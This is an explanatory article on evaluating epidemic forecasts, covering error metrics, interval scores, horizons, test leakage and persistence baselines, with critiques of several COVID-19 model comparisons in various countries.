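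Weeks near a peak also contribute most of the absolute error. Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as on raw counts, because a log error corresponds to an error in the epidemic's growth rate. Suppose cases start at 1,000 and grow exponentially at a rate of 0.05 a day for 14 days, reaching 2,014. A forecast based on a rate of 0.03 gives 1,522, and one based on 0.07 gives 2,664. Both rates are off by 0.02 a day, so both forecasts have a log error of 14 × 0.02 = 0.28, but the low forecast is off by 492 cases and the high one by 651.

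Like MAPE, absolute error penalizes underestimated growth less than overestimated growth. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on the log scale, the rankings of the models changed. The log scale penalized forecasts less for overshooting after a peak and more for missing the start of a new wave.

### Why errors on cumulative totals look small

Many studies forecast the running total of cases or deaths, which hides most of the error. *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases* uses MAPE to score forecasts of total cases one to four weeks ahead. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* mainly measures errors in total deaths because public debate had focused on those totals.

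If the state in the example had reported 1,000,000 cases before the test week, its true total at the end of the week would be 1,007,000.

| Forecast | Daily WAPE | Forecast total after 7 days | Error in that total | MAPE of the seven cumulative totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1,000 a day | 25.7% | 1,007,000 | 0% | 0.01% |
| B: 500 a day | 61.4% | 1,003,500 | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| No new cases | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.70% | 0.39% |

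A model that forecasts the sudden end of the epidemic is more than 99% accurate by this standard. The million old cases are in both the forecast and the true total, so they add nothing to the error but still enlarge the total it is divided by. The same error in new cases also becomes a smaller percentage as the pandemic goes on. If the state had started the week with 10,000 cases, the same forecast of new cases from B would have produced an error of 21% in the final total instead of 0.35%.

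Absolute errors are no easier to compare. For a forecast one day ahead, the error in the total equals the error in the daily count, because the previous day's total is known. Over longer forecasts, daily errors of the same sign add up in the total, so B's error of 500 on the first day grows to 3,500 by the seventh. Errors of opposite sign cancel, as A's do at the end of the week. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* reports percentage errors for all cases to date and for only the cases arising in its 28-day forecast window, and recommends the second measure for allocating resources.

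### Scoring ranges

These measures all score a single number per day, so they do not account for any uncertainty the forecaster reports. Official programmes ask forecasters to report that uncertainty, and the US Forecast Hub required a median and 11 central prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%, for each forecast. An 80% interval should contain the true value 80% of the time, with a 10% chance that the value falls above the interval and a 10% chance that it falls below. Earlier forecasting challenges for influenza and dengue had also required probabilities, because health departments have to prepare for plausible bad outcomes as well as the most likely one.

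The simplest check on such ranges is coverage, the share of true counts that fell inside the stated interval. For an 80% interval, coverage of 60% means the forecaster was overconfident, and 95% means the ranges were wider than necessary. Bracher and colleagues give an example from the 2016/17 influenza season in which one model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and another's covered all of them, so both models' intervals were too wide. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* reports overconfident case forecasts, with 95% intervals that covered less than half of outcomes while the major waves were growing.

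Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, since an absurdly wide interval always contains the truth. The interval score therefore adds the width of the interval to a penalty for each miss. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss with probability $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0)$$

Lower scores are better. A miss by one case costs 10 points for an 80% interval ($\alpha=0.2$) and 100 for a 98% interval, because a truth outside the wider interval should be much rarer. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

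$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The Forecast Hub used $K=11$, but a single 80% interval is enough to show how the score works. The three forecasters below all give a median of 1,000 for every day of the example week:

| 80% interval | Days covered | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | 5 of 7 | 254 |
| 600 to 1,500 | 5 of 7 | 231 |
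| 0 to 10,000 | 7 of 7 | 752 |

The narrow and medium intervals both have 71% coverage. The medium one has the better WIS because its two misses are smaller, which outweighs its greater width on the other five days. The widest interval never misses but has the worst WIS. If a forecaster gives only a single number, every interval shrinks to a point and the WIS equals the absolute error. Forecast A's average WIS is therefore its MAE of 257, so ranges and single numbers can be compared directly.

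The WIS is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The older logarithmic score is proper too, but it needs a probability for every possible outcome, which intervals do not provide. It also becomes infinitely bad if the forecaster gave the actual outcome zero probability. Bracher and colleagues consider the WIS more practical for a new disease, where nobody knows the range of likely counts in advance. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field.

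Because the WIS is in units of cases or deaths, large states and peak weeks dominate its average, as they dominate the MAE. One remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and counts before scoring. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* did this for England. Another is the relative WIS. For every pair of models, it divides one model's average score by the other's on the forecasts that both made, then takes the geometric mean of each model's ratios. Using only shared forecasts reduces the advantage a team could gain by skipping difficult weeks.

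### Matching the measure to the decision

The MAE suits a hospital scheduling staff day by day if each additional patient of error does about the same harm, whether the forecast is too high or too low. The RMSE is better if one large shortfall does more harm than several small ones. If running short is clearly worse than having spare capacity, the hospital needs a forecast that gives a range. For example, if a missing bed does nine times as much harm as an empty one, preparing for the 90th percentile of the forecast minimizes harm on average, and a score for that percentile matters more than the error of the median.

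A hospital ordering a week's supplies needs only the error in the weekly total, because daily errors that cancel within the week don't affect its order. By that measure, forecast A is perfect. A national agency distributing a fixed stock of medicine should add up absolute errors across regions, since a dose has the same value everywhere. A researcher choosing one model for many regions of different sizes learns more from each region's MAE relative to a baseline's MAE on the same days.

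Errors on the log scale are useful to officials who want early warning of a new wave, because missing a doubling from 50 to 100 cases counts about as much as missing one from 5,000 to 10,000. Errors in cumulative totals measure something narrower, such as how well a model predicts the number of people who will have died by a certain date. MAPE suits counts that stay well above zero and do not dip at weekends, so it is a poor fit for most raw daily series.

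## How horizon and test design decide the winner

Two studies that use the same error measure can rank the same models differently because they test different horizons or dates. The horizon matters because a small error in the growth rate compounds every day. Suppose a state reports 1,000 cases on the day of the forecast, and the logarithm of its daily count has been rising by 0.05 a day, or about 5%. One forecaster assumes that this growth will continue. Another uses persistence, which assumes that the count will stay at 1,000.

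| Days ahead | Exponential forecast | Its error if growth stops at once | Error of persistence if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,051 | 5% too high | 5% too low |
| 7 | 1,419 | 42% too high | 30% too low |
| 14 | 2,014 | 101% too high | 50% too low |
| 28 | 4,055 | 306% too high | 75% too low |

One day ahead, the forecasts differ by 51 cases, a gap that the weekday cycle can easily exceed. After 28 days they differ by 3,055, and the growth assumption matters more than anything else in the model. If a forecast's daily log growth is off by a constant $\delta$, the ratio of forecast to truth after $h$ days is $e^{\delta h}$. Extending the horizon from 7 to 28 days therefore raises that ratio to the fourth power.

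Real forecasts also became less accurate at longer horizons. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, examined the weekly case forecasts that teams sent to the US Forecast Hub. The models' MAPEs clustered just below 25% one week ahead and rose to about 50% four weeks ahead. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, the median error rose from 1.8% at one week to 24.6% at twelve. Errors also differed more between models at long horizons. At twelve weeks, the best global model had an error of 23.7%, and Imperial College London's had 98.8%.

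The baseline's error also grows with the horizon, so forecasting further ahead does not necessarily favor the more elaborate model. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* reports that its models' weighted interval scores were at best about 20% better than those of a flat forecast, and about 10% better at the longest horizons.

Averaging error over all horizons hides such changes. If growth continues in the example, the first week contributes less than 5% of persistence's total absolute error over 28 days, and the last week contributes about half. A model could have much lower error than the others in the first week and still have the highest 28-day average.

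### One test window or many

A fixed-origin test makes all its forecasts from one date, so a single series gives only one error at each horizon, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out. Zhao and colleagues used this design for their one-week test. A rolling-origin test repeats the forecast from many successive dates and averages the errors. Tashman, who analysed both designs in 2000, noted that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures they chose but had not formally analysed how they ran their tests.

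A model tested on a single window can score well because its assumption happens to suit that window. Suppose three simple rules each forecast one week from a starting count of 1,000. The table gives each rule's MAE for weeks in which cases rise by 0.05 a day on the log scale, stay level, or fall by 0.05 a day.

| Rule | Rising week | Level week | Falling week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast a rise | 0 | 228 | 405 | 211 |
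| Persistence | 228 | 0 | 177 | 135 |
| Always forecast a fall | 405 | 177 | 0 | 194 |

If a study tested only the falling week, the third rule would score perfectly. An ARIMA model that extended a recent decline, an SEIR model with a low transmission rate, or a network trained mostly on short waves would score equally well. The study would have to test the other weeks to find that these models cannot forecast a rise.

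Chharia and colleagues found that model rankings changed with the test period. They divided July 2020 to January 2022 into four waves and scored forecasts made four weeks ahead. A different model had the lowest MAPE in each wave. Ensembles had the highest average error of any category in the first wave and the lowest in the second. The number of models that beat both a flat baseline and a linear trend was 4, 13, 32 and 17 in successive waves. The first count was low partly because many teams had not yet started.

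The lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) over the whole period was 5%, compared with 31% for the next-best model. But the model with the lowest error had forecast only a short stretch in which cases never changed direction, and its forecasts ended after the second wave. The other models were also tested on turning points.

Adding forecast origins helps little if they all fall in the same phase of the epidemic. Thirty daily origins within one decline mostly repeat the same test, and with a seven-day horizon, consecutive tests share six days. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021* therefore separates rising, peak, falling and low phases. Teams generally forecast too few cases while counts were rising and too many while they were falling. Most scored better at peaks and in low phases, so a test made up mainly of low-phase weeks would overstate their reliability.

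Researchers running a rolling test must also decide whether to re-estimate a model's parameters at each forecast origin or keep the old parameters and add only the new counts. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, forecasters usually refit ARIMA models at every origin but retrain machine-learning models only occasionally. If a study follows this custom, any advantage for ARIMA may come partly from more recently estimated parameters. For a fair comparison, *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends using the same origins for every method, fixing all choices before the final test period, and reporting any excluded origins.

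### Information from the test period

Freezing choices matters because tuning a model on the test data lowers its measured error through luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a network that are all equally good. Each has an expected MAE of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 from chance. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will have an MAE of about 81 on average. An equally accurate rival tested in only one version will average 100.

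Zhao and colleagues risked picking SARIMA settings that did well by luck, because their grid had 3,750 combinations. All of them were tested on the same held-out days, so their errors were correlated and luck probably helped the best one less than it would have in 3,750 independent attempts. A persistence forecast has no settings to choose, so it cannot benefit from this kind of selection.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines test-set erosion as any use of test results to help choose inputs, models or stopping points, or even to decide which findings to emphasise. Researchers can avoid it by choosing settings on an earlier validation period and leaving the test data unused until the end. If they later change the model in response to the test results, they need fresh data for the next evaluation.

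Splitting the data at random causes another kind of leakage. A network's examples overlap, so near-copies of a test example can end up in the training set. If the network must forecast days 101 to 107 in a test example, the training set may contain one example with days 100 to 106 as its target and another with days 102 to 108, which together include all seven values being tested.

In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured a related effect with an LSTM that forecast daily temperatures. They compared building the windows before and after dividing the data. Under ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, building them before the division lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30. With simple splits into earlier and later data, the difference was typically below 5%. The same mechanism applies to epidemic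 forecasts, though the percentages may differ.

Smoothing a whole series before splitting it also leaks information. A centred seven-day average $s_t$ uses the count $y_t$ for the day itself, the three counts before it and the three after it:

$$s_t=\frac17\sum_{k=-3}^{3}y_{t+k},\qquad s_t-s_{t-1}=\frac{y_{t+3}-y_{t-4}}{7}$$

The last average in the training period therefore includes three counts from the test period. The second equation shows why one-day forecasts of a smoothed series look so accurate. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven counts, so the change between them is only a seventh of the difference between two counts a week apart. If those counts are 1,000 and 1,700, the average moves by 100.

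An average of the current day and the previous six uses no future counts, but consecutive averages share six of their seven days. Forecasting the average one day ahead is therefore much easier than forecasting the raw count one day ahead. The overlap disappears when the forecast is seven days ahead. Later corrections to published counts can also leak information, even if the researcher splits the series correctly.

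### Missing and weak baselines

When a paper omits the persistence baseline, readers can sometimes calculate the baseline's error themselves. If a chart shows daily cases rising from 1,000 to 1,150 over a week, a persistence forecast of 1,000 would have been 13% too low on the final day, so a model with a 15% error on that day did worse than persistence.

One baseline may not be enough. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* uses three: persistence, extrapolation of the growth between the last two observations, and exponential smoothing. The team had specified only persistence in advance and added the other two when it saw the need for simple but less naive comparisons. The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to perform well. In Chharia and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the models failed to beat the flat baseline, but only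 about one-third failed to beat the linear trend.

No baseline suits every epidemic, and *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* acknowledges that the right choice is not obvious. The EPIFORGE guidelines, in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, therefore recommend that researchers include a comparator and justify their choice. The baseline also has to forecast under the same conditions as the models it is compared with, and in one recent comparison it did not.

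### Persistence against SEIR in four countries

Satwani and Mishra tested five models on cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan over the 223 days from 30 July 2022 to 9 March 2023. The first two were persistence and the SEIR model with a flexible transmission rate. The next two were hybrids that used machine learning, one to predict the transmission rate and the other to predict the SEIR model's error. The fifth was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree groups similar days in the training data and forecasts the average outcome of the matching group.

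The MAE, in cases per day, was lowest for persistence everywhere:

| Model | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 179 | 2,207 | 759 | 3,302 |
| SEIR | 3,122 | 29,660 | 15,232 | 76,393 |
| Hybrid, learned transmission | 3,122 | 29,754 | 15,256 | 76,193 |
| Hybrid, learned error | 4,377 | 28,303 | 13,875 | 75,810 |
| Random forest | 5,875 | 30,247 | 7,174 | 77,270 |

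The SEIR model's error was 13 times that of persistence in the United States and 23 times in Japan. Satwani and Mishra also applied the Diebold–Mariano test, which assesses whether a difference between two models' errors could be due to chance. The p-value was below 0.001 for persistence against every other model in every country, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the test cannot correct for differences in the information the models received.

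The persistence forecast used the previous day's true value throughout the test, so its horizon was always one day. The SEIR model had a frozen transmission rate and used no case data after 29 July 2022. Over 223 days, an error of 0.01 in daily log growth makes the final forecast wrong by a factor of about nine, if depletion of susceptible people plays little part.

Even a correct compartmental model needs recent data. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasts of simulated epidemics among 5,000 people, where the forecaster knows the exact equations and parameters. Forecasts that run those equations from the infections on day 0 get the timing wrong and score far worse than forecasts that start from the state of the epidemic on day 20.

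The random forest's handicap was old data. Satwani and Mishra call its forecasts one-step-ahead, but the newest case figure among its inputs was the average for seven days earlier. It also used past reproduction numbers, which the SEIR model held constant during the test, so these inputs stopped changing after four weeks. By a rough calculation from the published split, the forest's training data ended around mid-December 2021, more than seven months before the test began. A forest cannot forecast a count above the highest in its training data, and Japan's largest wave came in July and August 2022.

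Persistence also benefited from the centred average. Satwani and Mishra smoothed each series with it and scored every model against the smoothed values. To forecast the average for a Wednesday, persistence used Tuesday's average, which includes the raw counts for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, so nobody could have made the forecast before Friday's count came out. The published error therefore measures the day-to-day change in the smoothed series, which is much smaller than the error a health department would have faced.

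Persistence also appeared to time peaks well, with an error of no more than one day in any country, because a forecast that copies yesterday's value follows every peak without predicting it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that such forecasts look excellent on charts because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves and overlook the vertical gap, which is the actual error.

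### A forecast of almost zero

India's SEIR result has a separate problem. Its MAPE of 100.00% points to a forecast of zero, and the other published figures confirm this. With a forecast of zero, the MAE equals the average true count, so that average was 3,122. Together with the published RMSE of 5,699, this gives

$$R^2=1-\frac{5{,}699^2}{5{,}699^2-3{,}122^2}=-0.429$$

which matches the published value. $R^2$ compares a model's squared error with that of a constant forecast at the test period's true average, and a negative value means the model did worse. The SEIR model's $R^2$ was negative in all four countries.

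The long horizon does not explain India's MAPE of 100.00%. For the error to round to that figure, the forecast for even the first test day can have been at most about 1% of the true count, so the fitted epidemic had already collapsed by the end of the training period. The reason may be India's fitted reporting fraction of 0.040. India had confirmed about 44 million cases by then, which at that fraction would mean 1.1 billion infections, or roughly 80% of the population. Because the equations do not allow reinfection, the model may have had too few susceptible people left to sustain the epidemic.

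This forecast of almost zero still had a much lower MAPE than the error-learning hybrid (1,021%) and the random forest (2,011%), but the hybrid had a lower RMSE than the SEIR model.

The published figures can also be used to estimate how persistence would have done in India without daily updates. With daily updates, persistence copies the series one day late, so its peak should also come one day late, as it did in Japan. In the other three countries the timing error was zero, almost certainly because cases were already falling on 30 July and never returned to that level during the test. The SEIR model's timing error was also zero there, but so would be that of any forecast that fell from the first day.

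The highest of a set of positive counts is at least their mean square divided by their mean, which for India is $5{,}699^2/3{,}122$, or about 10,400 cases. A persistence forecast that repeated the value for 29 July throughout the test would have been too high by at least 7,280 cases a day on average, more than twice the SEIR model's error. With the same information, the model that forecast almost no cases would have beaten persistence because the test period began in a decline.

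### What a fair version would look like

A fair version would start every model from the same forecast origins and give it only the raw counts up to each origin. The 223 days leave room for 28 weekly origins, each followed by a full four weeks of outcomes. Persistence would repeat the last day's count for all 28 days, and a second baseline would repeat the last week's counts to allow for the weekday cycle.

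The researcher would also re-estimate the SEIR model's transmission rate and current number of infections at each forecast origin. They would need to retrain the random forest on the same schedule, with the latest counts among its inputs and a separate forest for each horizon. They would choose all settings using only data from before 30 July 2022. They would then report errors for raw counts or weekly totals, separately for 7, 14 and 28 days ahead and for rising and falling periods.

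Satwani and Mishra's results cannot show which model would perform best in that test. They show that an SEIR model with a fixed transmission rate forecasts the next seven months poorly, and that neither hybrid corrected this. Satwani and Mishra also avoided a common mistake by fitting the transmission rate only to data from before the test.

### Checklist for reading a comparison

- Did every model forecast the same number of days ahead, and does the study report each horizon separately?
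- What was the newest count that each model could use for each forecast?
- How many forecast origins did the researchers use, and did these include rising, peaking and falling counts?
- Did every model forecast from every origin, with the same schedule for refitting?
- Did the researchers choose all settings before they looked at the test results, and did they try a similar number for each model?
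- If the counts are averages, do these include later days, and do the forecast and the last known value share any counts?
- Is there a persistence baseline and, for raw daily counts, one that repeats the previous week?
- Could a forecast of zero, or one that always falls, have produced the winning score?

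## Comparisons on single countries and states

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters compared with a forecaster's other decisions. In forecasts for California, New York, Texas, Minnesota and Hawaii, they varied the model (SARIMA, SEIR-HCD or ACTS), the length of the training series and the model's settings, one at a time.

Their starting point was SEIR-HCD, which ranked in the middle overall, with 200 days of training data and settings that gave average results. The other training periods were the days since mid-December 2020, when vaccines appeared, and the full series. The table gives the average improvement in Accuracy, their main measure, from picking the best alternative:

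| Forecast | Model | Training length | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 7 days | 27.38% | 21.98% | 15.71% |
| Cases, 28 days | 27.96% | 16.44% | 10.33% |
| Deaths, 7 days | 27.15% | 17.87% | 11.96% |
| Deaths, 28 days | 19.04% | 14.79% | 9.62% |

Choosing a better model brought the largest gain in all four tasks, and choosing a bad one caused the largest loss. For 28-day case forecasts, the best and worst models were 35.50% apart, compared with 13.97% for training lengths and 9.28% for settings. Zhao and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 before comparing them, so a gain of 27%, for example, does not mean 27% fewer miscounted cases.

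Zhao and colleagues picked each best option using the same days they scored it on, so a forecaster working in real time would gain less. They also tested each horizon on only one window, and the 7-day window was the last week of the 28-day window.

Their description implies that they varied the training length and the settings only for SEIR-HCD. If so, the smaller effects of those two decisions may not apply to SARIMA or ACTS.

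Zhao and colleagues did not publish errors for individual models or include a persistence baseline. Since SEIR-HCD ranked in the middle, either SARIMA or ACTS must have done better overall, but they do not say which, and they do not name a best model for all settings. Their result, now five years old, helps explain why papers disagree about the best model, but it does not settle the disagreement.

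### One-day forecasts in Malaysia and Kenya

Two teams concluded in 2025 that neural networks forecast COVID-19 cases better than ARIMA, but neither comparison supports that conclusion. Mahmud, Noor and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, used daily figures from Malaysia's health ministry for 4 January to 18 September 2021. They set aside the first 180 days for training, the next 39 for validation and the last 39 for testing. They compared ARIMA, an LSTM and a hybrid in which an LSTM corrects the ARIMA forecast:

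| Series | Measure | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | MAE | 1,326 | 1,545 | 1,298 |
| New cases | MAPE | 6.55% | 8.09% | 6.43% |
| Recoveries | MAE | 1,584 | 2,240 | 1,583 |
| Recoveries | MAPE | 8.07% | 11.35% | 8.06% |
| Deaths | MAE | 43.6 | 124.9 | 45.1 |
| Deaths | MAPE | 14.39% | 42.06% | 15.28% |

Mahmud and colleagues write in their discussion that the LSTM significantly outperformed ARIMA, but in their results, ARIMA had the lower error for cases, recoveries and deaths. The hybrid's MAPE in the discussion is 10.58% for cases and 2.626% for deaths, and neither figure matches the results above.

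The figure for deaths cannot come from the separate forecast for 12–18 September either. The hybrid model predicted between 365 and 410 deaths a day that week, but the true count was 592 on 12 September and about 292 on 13 September. The errors on those two days and on 15 September are enough to put the week's MAPE above 10%.

The main test by Mahmud and colleagues almost certainly used one-day forecasts. They differenced the case series four times, which makes a long ARIMA forecast follow a cubic curve. Such a curve would be very unlikely to stay within 6.55% of the actual counts for 39 days unless the model received each day's count before forecasting the next.

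Mahmud and colleagues also gave ARIMA an advantage when they chose its settings. They tried several orders, kept the one with the best scores, and reported those same scores as the result. This could explain part of the gap of 219 cases a day between ARIMA and the LSTM. It is less likely to explain the result for deaths, where the LSTM's error was nearly three times ARIMA's.

*Statistical, machine learning, and deep learning models for COVID-19 forecasting in Kenya* (Kiarie, Mwalili and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. It used 499 days of health ministry data, from 15 April 2020 to 26 August 2021, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For the series it calls total cases, the MAPE was 82.0% for ARIMA, 2.5% for an LSTM and 1.5% for a gated recurrent unit, a simplified LSTM with two gates. A random forest, which is not a neural network, had the lowest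 error, at 0.27%.

Kiarie and colleagues describe their forecasts as one step ahead, but this is hard to believe for ARIMA. Their ARIMA(4,1,0) model could be wrong by 82% on average one day ahead only if the series changed sharply from day to day, and then the networks could hardly have come within 3%. ARIMA probably forecast the whole test period from a single origin, while the other models received new data every day.

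The published figures support this reading. The RMSE and $R^2$ together reveal the standard deviation of the true values in the test:

$$\text{standard deviation}=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

For ARIMA this gives $13{,}871/\sqrt{1+9.227}=4{,}337$, and for the simplest recurrent network $365/\sqrt{1-0.9929}=4{,}336$. The two models therefore seem to have been tested on the same days, and the difference in error more likely comes from the information each was given.

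The Kenyan data also raise doubts. The deaths series ranges from 10.03 to 1,428.24, although death counts should be whole numbers. Its minimum, quartiles, mean and maximum are all 40% of those for critical cases, and severe cases are always 47.6% of total cases. Someone must have smoothed the counts or calculated one series from another. The low errors for deaths are therefore not separate evidence, and none of the results shows how the models would handle raw daily reports.

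### One week ahead in US states

Two comparisons from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had only a few months of data, but both comparisons gave the model families more equal conditions. In *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020) forecast cumulative infections and deaths in US states for three separate weeks, tuning the networks on data from before each week.

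They compared six networks with two compartmental models. SuEIR adds a group for unreported cases to the SEIR model. ST-SuEIR, their own extension, also lets infection pass between neighbouring states and lets each state's transmission rate change over time. The table gives the MAE for running totals:

| Model | Infections, 13–19 July | Infections, 23–29 August | Infections, 6–12 September | Deaths, 13–19 July | Deaths, 23–29 August | Deaths, 6–12 September |
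|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 8,379 | 559 | 775 | 257 | 30 | 33 |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5,172 | 781 | 728 | 99 | 40 | 35 |
| Transformer | 8,225 | 1,282 | 1,301 | 2,546 | 46 | 41 |
| Neural differential equation | 7,283 | 682 | 858 | 173 | 43 | 35 |
| Graph convolution network | 6,843 | 1,066 | 1,605 | 266 | 55 | 44 |
| Graph attention network | 4,155 | 1,003 | 1,065 | 153 | 51 | 40 |
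| SuEIR | 1,746 | 639 | 888 | 136 | 39 | 47 |
| ST-SuEIR | 818 | 514 | 600 | 109 | 41 | 39 |

If a model's forecast is off by the same number of cases every day for a week, its error in the running total averages four times that number. ST-SuEIR's July error of 818 infections would correspond to about 205 a day, and the graph attention network's 4,155 to about 1,040.

ST-SuEIR had the lowest error for infections in all three weeks. It was 80% more accurate than the best network in July, 8% more accurate in August and 18% in September. Wang, Maddix and colleagues report an overall error reduction of 57.4%, much of which comes from the July week.

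The best network for infections also changed each time, from the graph attention network in July to the fully connected network in August and the LSTM in September. The fully connected network, the simplest of the six, had been the worst in July. A study that tested only one network in one of these weeks could have reached very different conclusions about deep learning, depending on the network and the week.

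Wang, Maddix and colleagues attribute the networks' errors to distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data. To test this, they trained four networks on simulated SEIR epidemics with transmission rates between 0.45 and 0.9. On new epidemics from the same range, the RMSE was between 1.04 and 1.25. When the rate fell to between 0.3 and 0.45, as it might after a lockdown, the RMSE rose to between 3.20 and 4.23.

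The result for a compartmental model fitted to each simulated epidemic barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.91. But the model used the same equations that had generated the data, an advantage forecasters don't have with a real epidemic. The networks had 90 days of history in July and 131 before the August test, so a shortage of data may also have contributed to the large errors in July.

Wang, Adiga and colleagues included a persistence baseline, which Wang, Maddix and colleagues did not. Wang, Adiga and colleagues forecast weekly cases in the 50 states, and their one-week-ahead forecasts covered the 14 weeks from the week ending 23 May 2020 to the week ending 22 August. Their SEIR model held the reproduction number at its latest fitted value.

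The table gives the RMSE in cases per week. The LSTM and autoregressive rows are averages over several versions, while the ensemble is a small network that combines the forecasts of other networks:

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1,095 | 1,936 | 1,969 | 2,466 |
| Network ensemble | 1,261 | 1,548 | 1,598 | 2,107 |
| LSTM | 2,031 | 2,682 | 3,576 | 4,483 |
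| SEIR | 2,310 | 3,362 | 4,558 | 4,635 |
| Autoregressive | 3,255 | 3,546 | 3,822 | 4,933 |

One week ahead, persistence beat every other method, and the average LSTM had almost twice its error. Persistence also had the lowest MAPE, though the value of 796% mostly reflects weeks with very few cases. For US counties, persistence again had the lowest one-week RMSE, at 37 cases, compared with 46 for the ensemble and 60 for the average LSTM.

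The last row is weak evidence about a well-chosen ARIMA model, because one of the four models it averages was a vector autoregression, which forecasts each state from the last three weeks of all 50 states. That model needs 150 coefficients per state, but there were only 25 weeks of data. If its error were 8,520 cases and the other three models had errors of 1,500, the average would be the published 3,255. Wang, Adiga and colleagues dropped the vector autoregression from the county results because it failed to make reasonable forecasts.

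For eight whole countries, the SEIR model had the lowest one-week RMSE, at 8,761 cases, against 15,427 for persistence, 18,167 for the ensemble and 28,023 for the average LSTM. The group included India and Brazil, where long periods of growth that summer favoured SEIR over persistence. The largest countries dominate the RMSE, so this result may depend on only two or three epidemics.

### Two weeks and beyond

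In US states, the ensemble became more accurate than persistence at longer horizons, with an RMSE 20% lower at two weeks, 19% lower at three and 15% lower at four. In counties, persistence still had the lower RMSE at two weeks, by one case, but the ensemble's was nine cases lower at four weeks.

This lead may come from leakage. To forecast a given week, Wang, Adiga and colleagues trained the ensemble on the same region's "other time points", which apparently included later weeks. None of the network categories without this step beat persistence in US states at any horizon.

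Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat (2024), in *Accuracy of COVID-19 Prediction Modeling Techniques*, tested all three families on weekly cases in Thailand. They trained SEIR, ARIMA and LSTM models on the 52 weeks to 29 December 2020, forecast one, two, four and eight weeks ahead, then added a week of data and repeated the process until 29 June 2021. This gave 26 one-week forecasts and 19 eight-week ones. The table gives the MAPE for the whole country:

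| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR | 21.12% | 32.35% | 49.84% | 78.70% |
| ARIMA | 22.54% | 30.92% | 53.55% | 84.91% |
| LSTM | 19.65% | 28.95% | 47.78% | 75.03% |

The LSTM had the lowest error at every horizon, beating the next-best model by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. It also had the lowest error in Greater Bangkok and in the other provinces, but these areas went through the same waves, so they provide little independent evidence. Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat did not test whether chance could explain the differences. The LSTM's MAE was lower at two weeks (2,111 cases) than at one week (2,224), which suggests that the averages are noisy.

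The LSTM's first place is still surprising given how little data it had. It had two layers of 50 units, or more than 30,000 weights, and only 48 training examples for its first one-week forecast. Weekly retraining probably helped by adding each new peak to the data that set the scale, and weekly totals had no weekday cycle to learn.

The team manually revised the SEIR model's starting values if its MAPE over the latest four weeks exceeded 30%, and an epidemiologist and an infectious disease expert approved the changes. The study was retrospective, so the experts' knowledge of later weeks may have influenced the revisions and made SEIR look more accurate than it would have been at the time.

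Thammawijaya and Suphanchaimat also observed that all the forecasts changed more slowly than the real counts. A persistence forecast lags in the same way, so it would have been a natural comparison, but they did not include one. At eight weeks, even the LSTM's error was not far below 100%, which is the error from forecasting zero cases.

Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios (2025), in *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources*, examined whether the best model depends on the phase of the epidemic. They forecast daily cases in Cyprus up to 21 days ahead, using data from October 2020 to December 2022. They compared ARIMAX (ARIMA with outside variables) and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They did not test a neural network.

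The table gives the MAPE for the last of their three test periods, averaged over all days up to each horizon. The first number in each cell is for XGBoost and the second for ARIMAX:

| Horizon | All days | During the wave | Outside the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22.8% / 19.6% | 17.0% / 17.6% | 24.0% / 20.0% |
| 14 days | 33.2% / 26.5% | 20.2% / 33.0% | 35.8% / 25.2% |
| 21 days | 43.5% / 31.5% | 27.3% / 43.7% | 46.8% / 29.0% |

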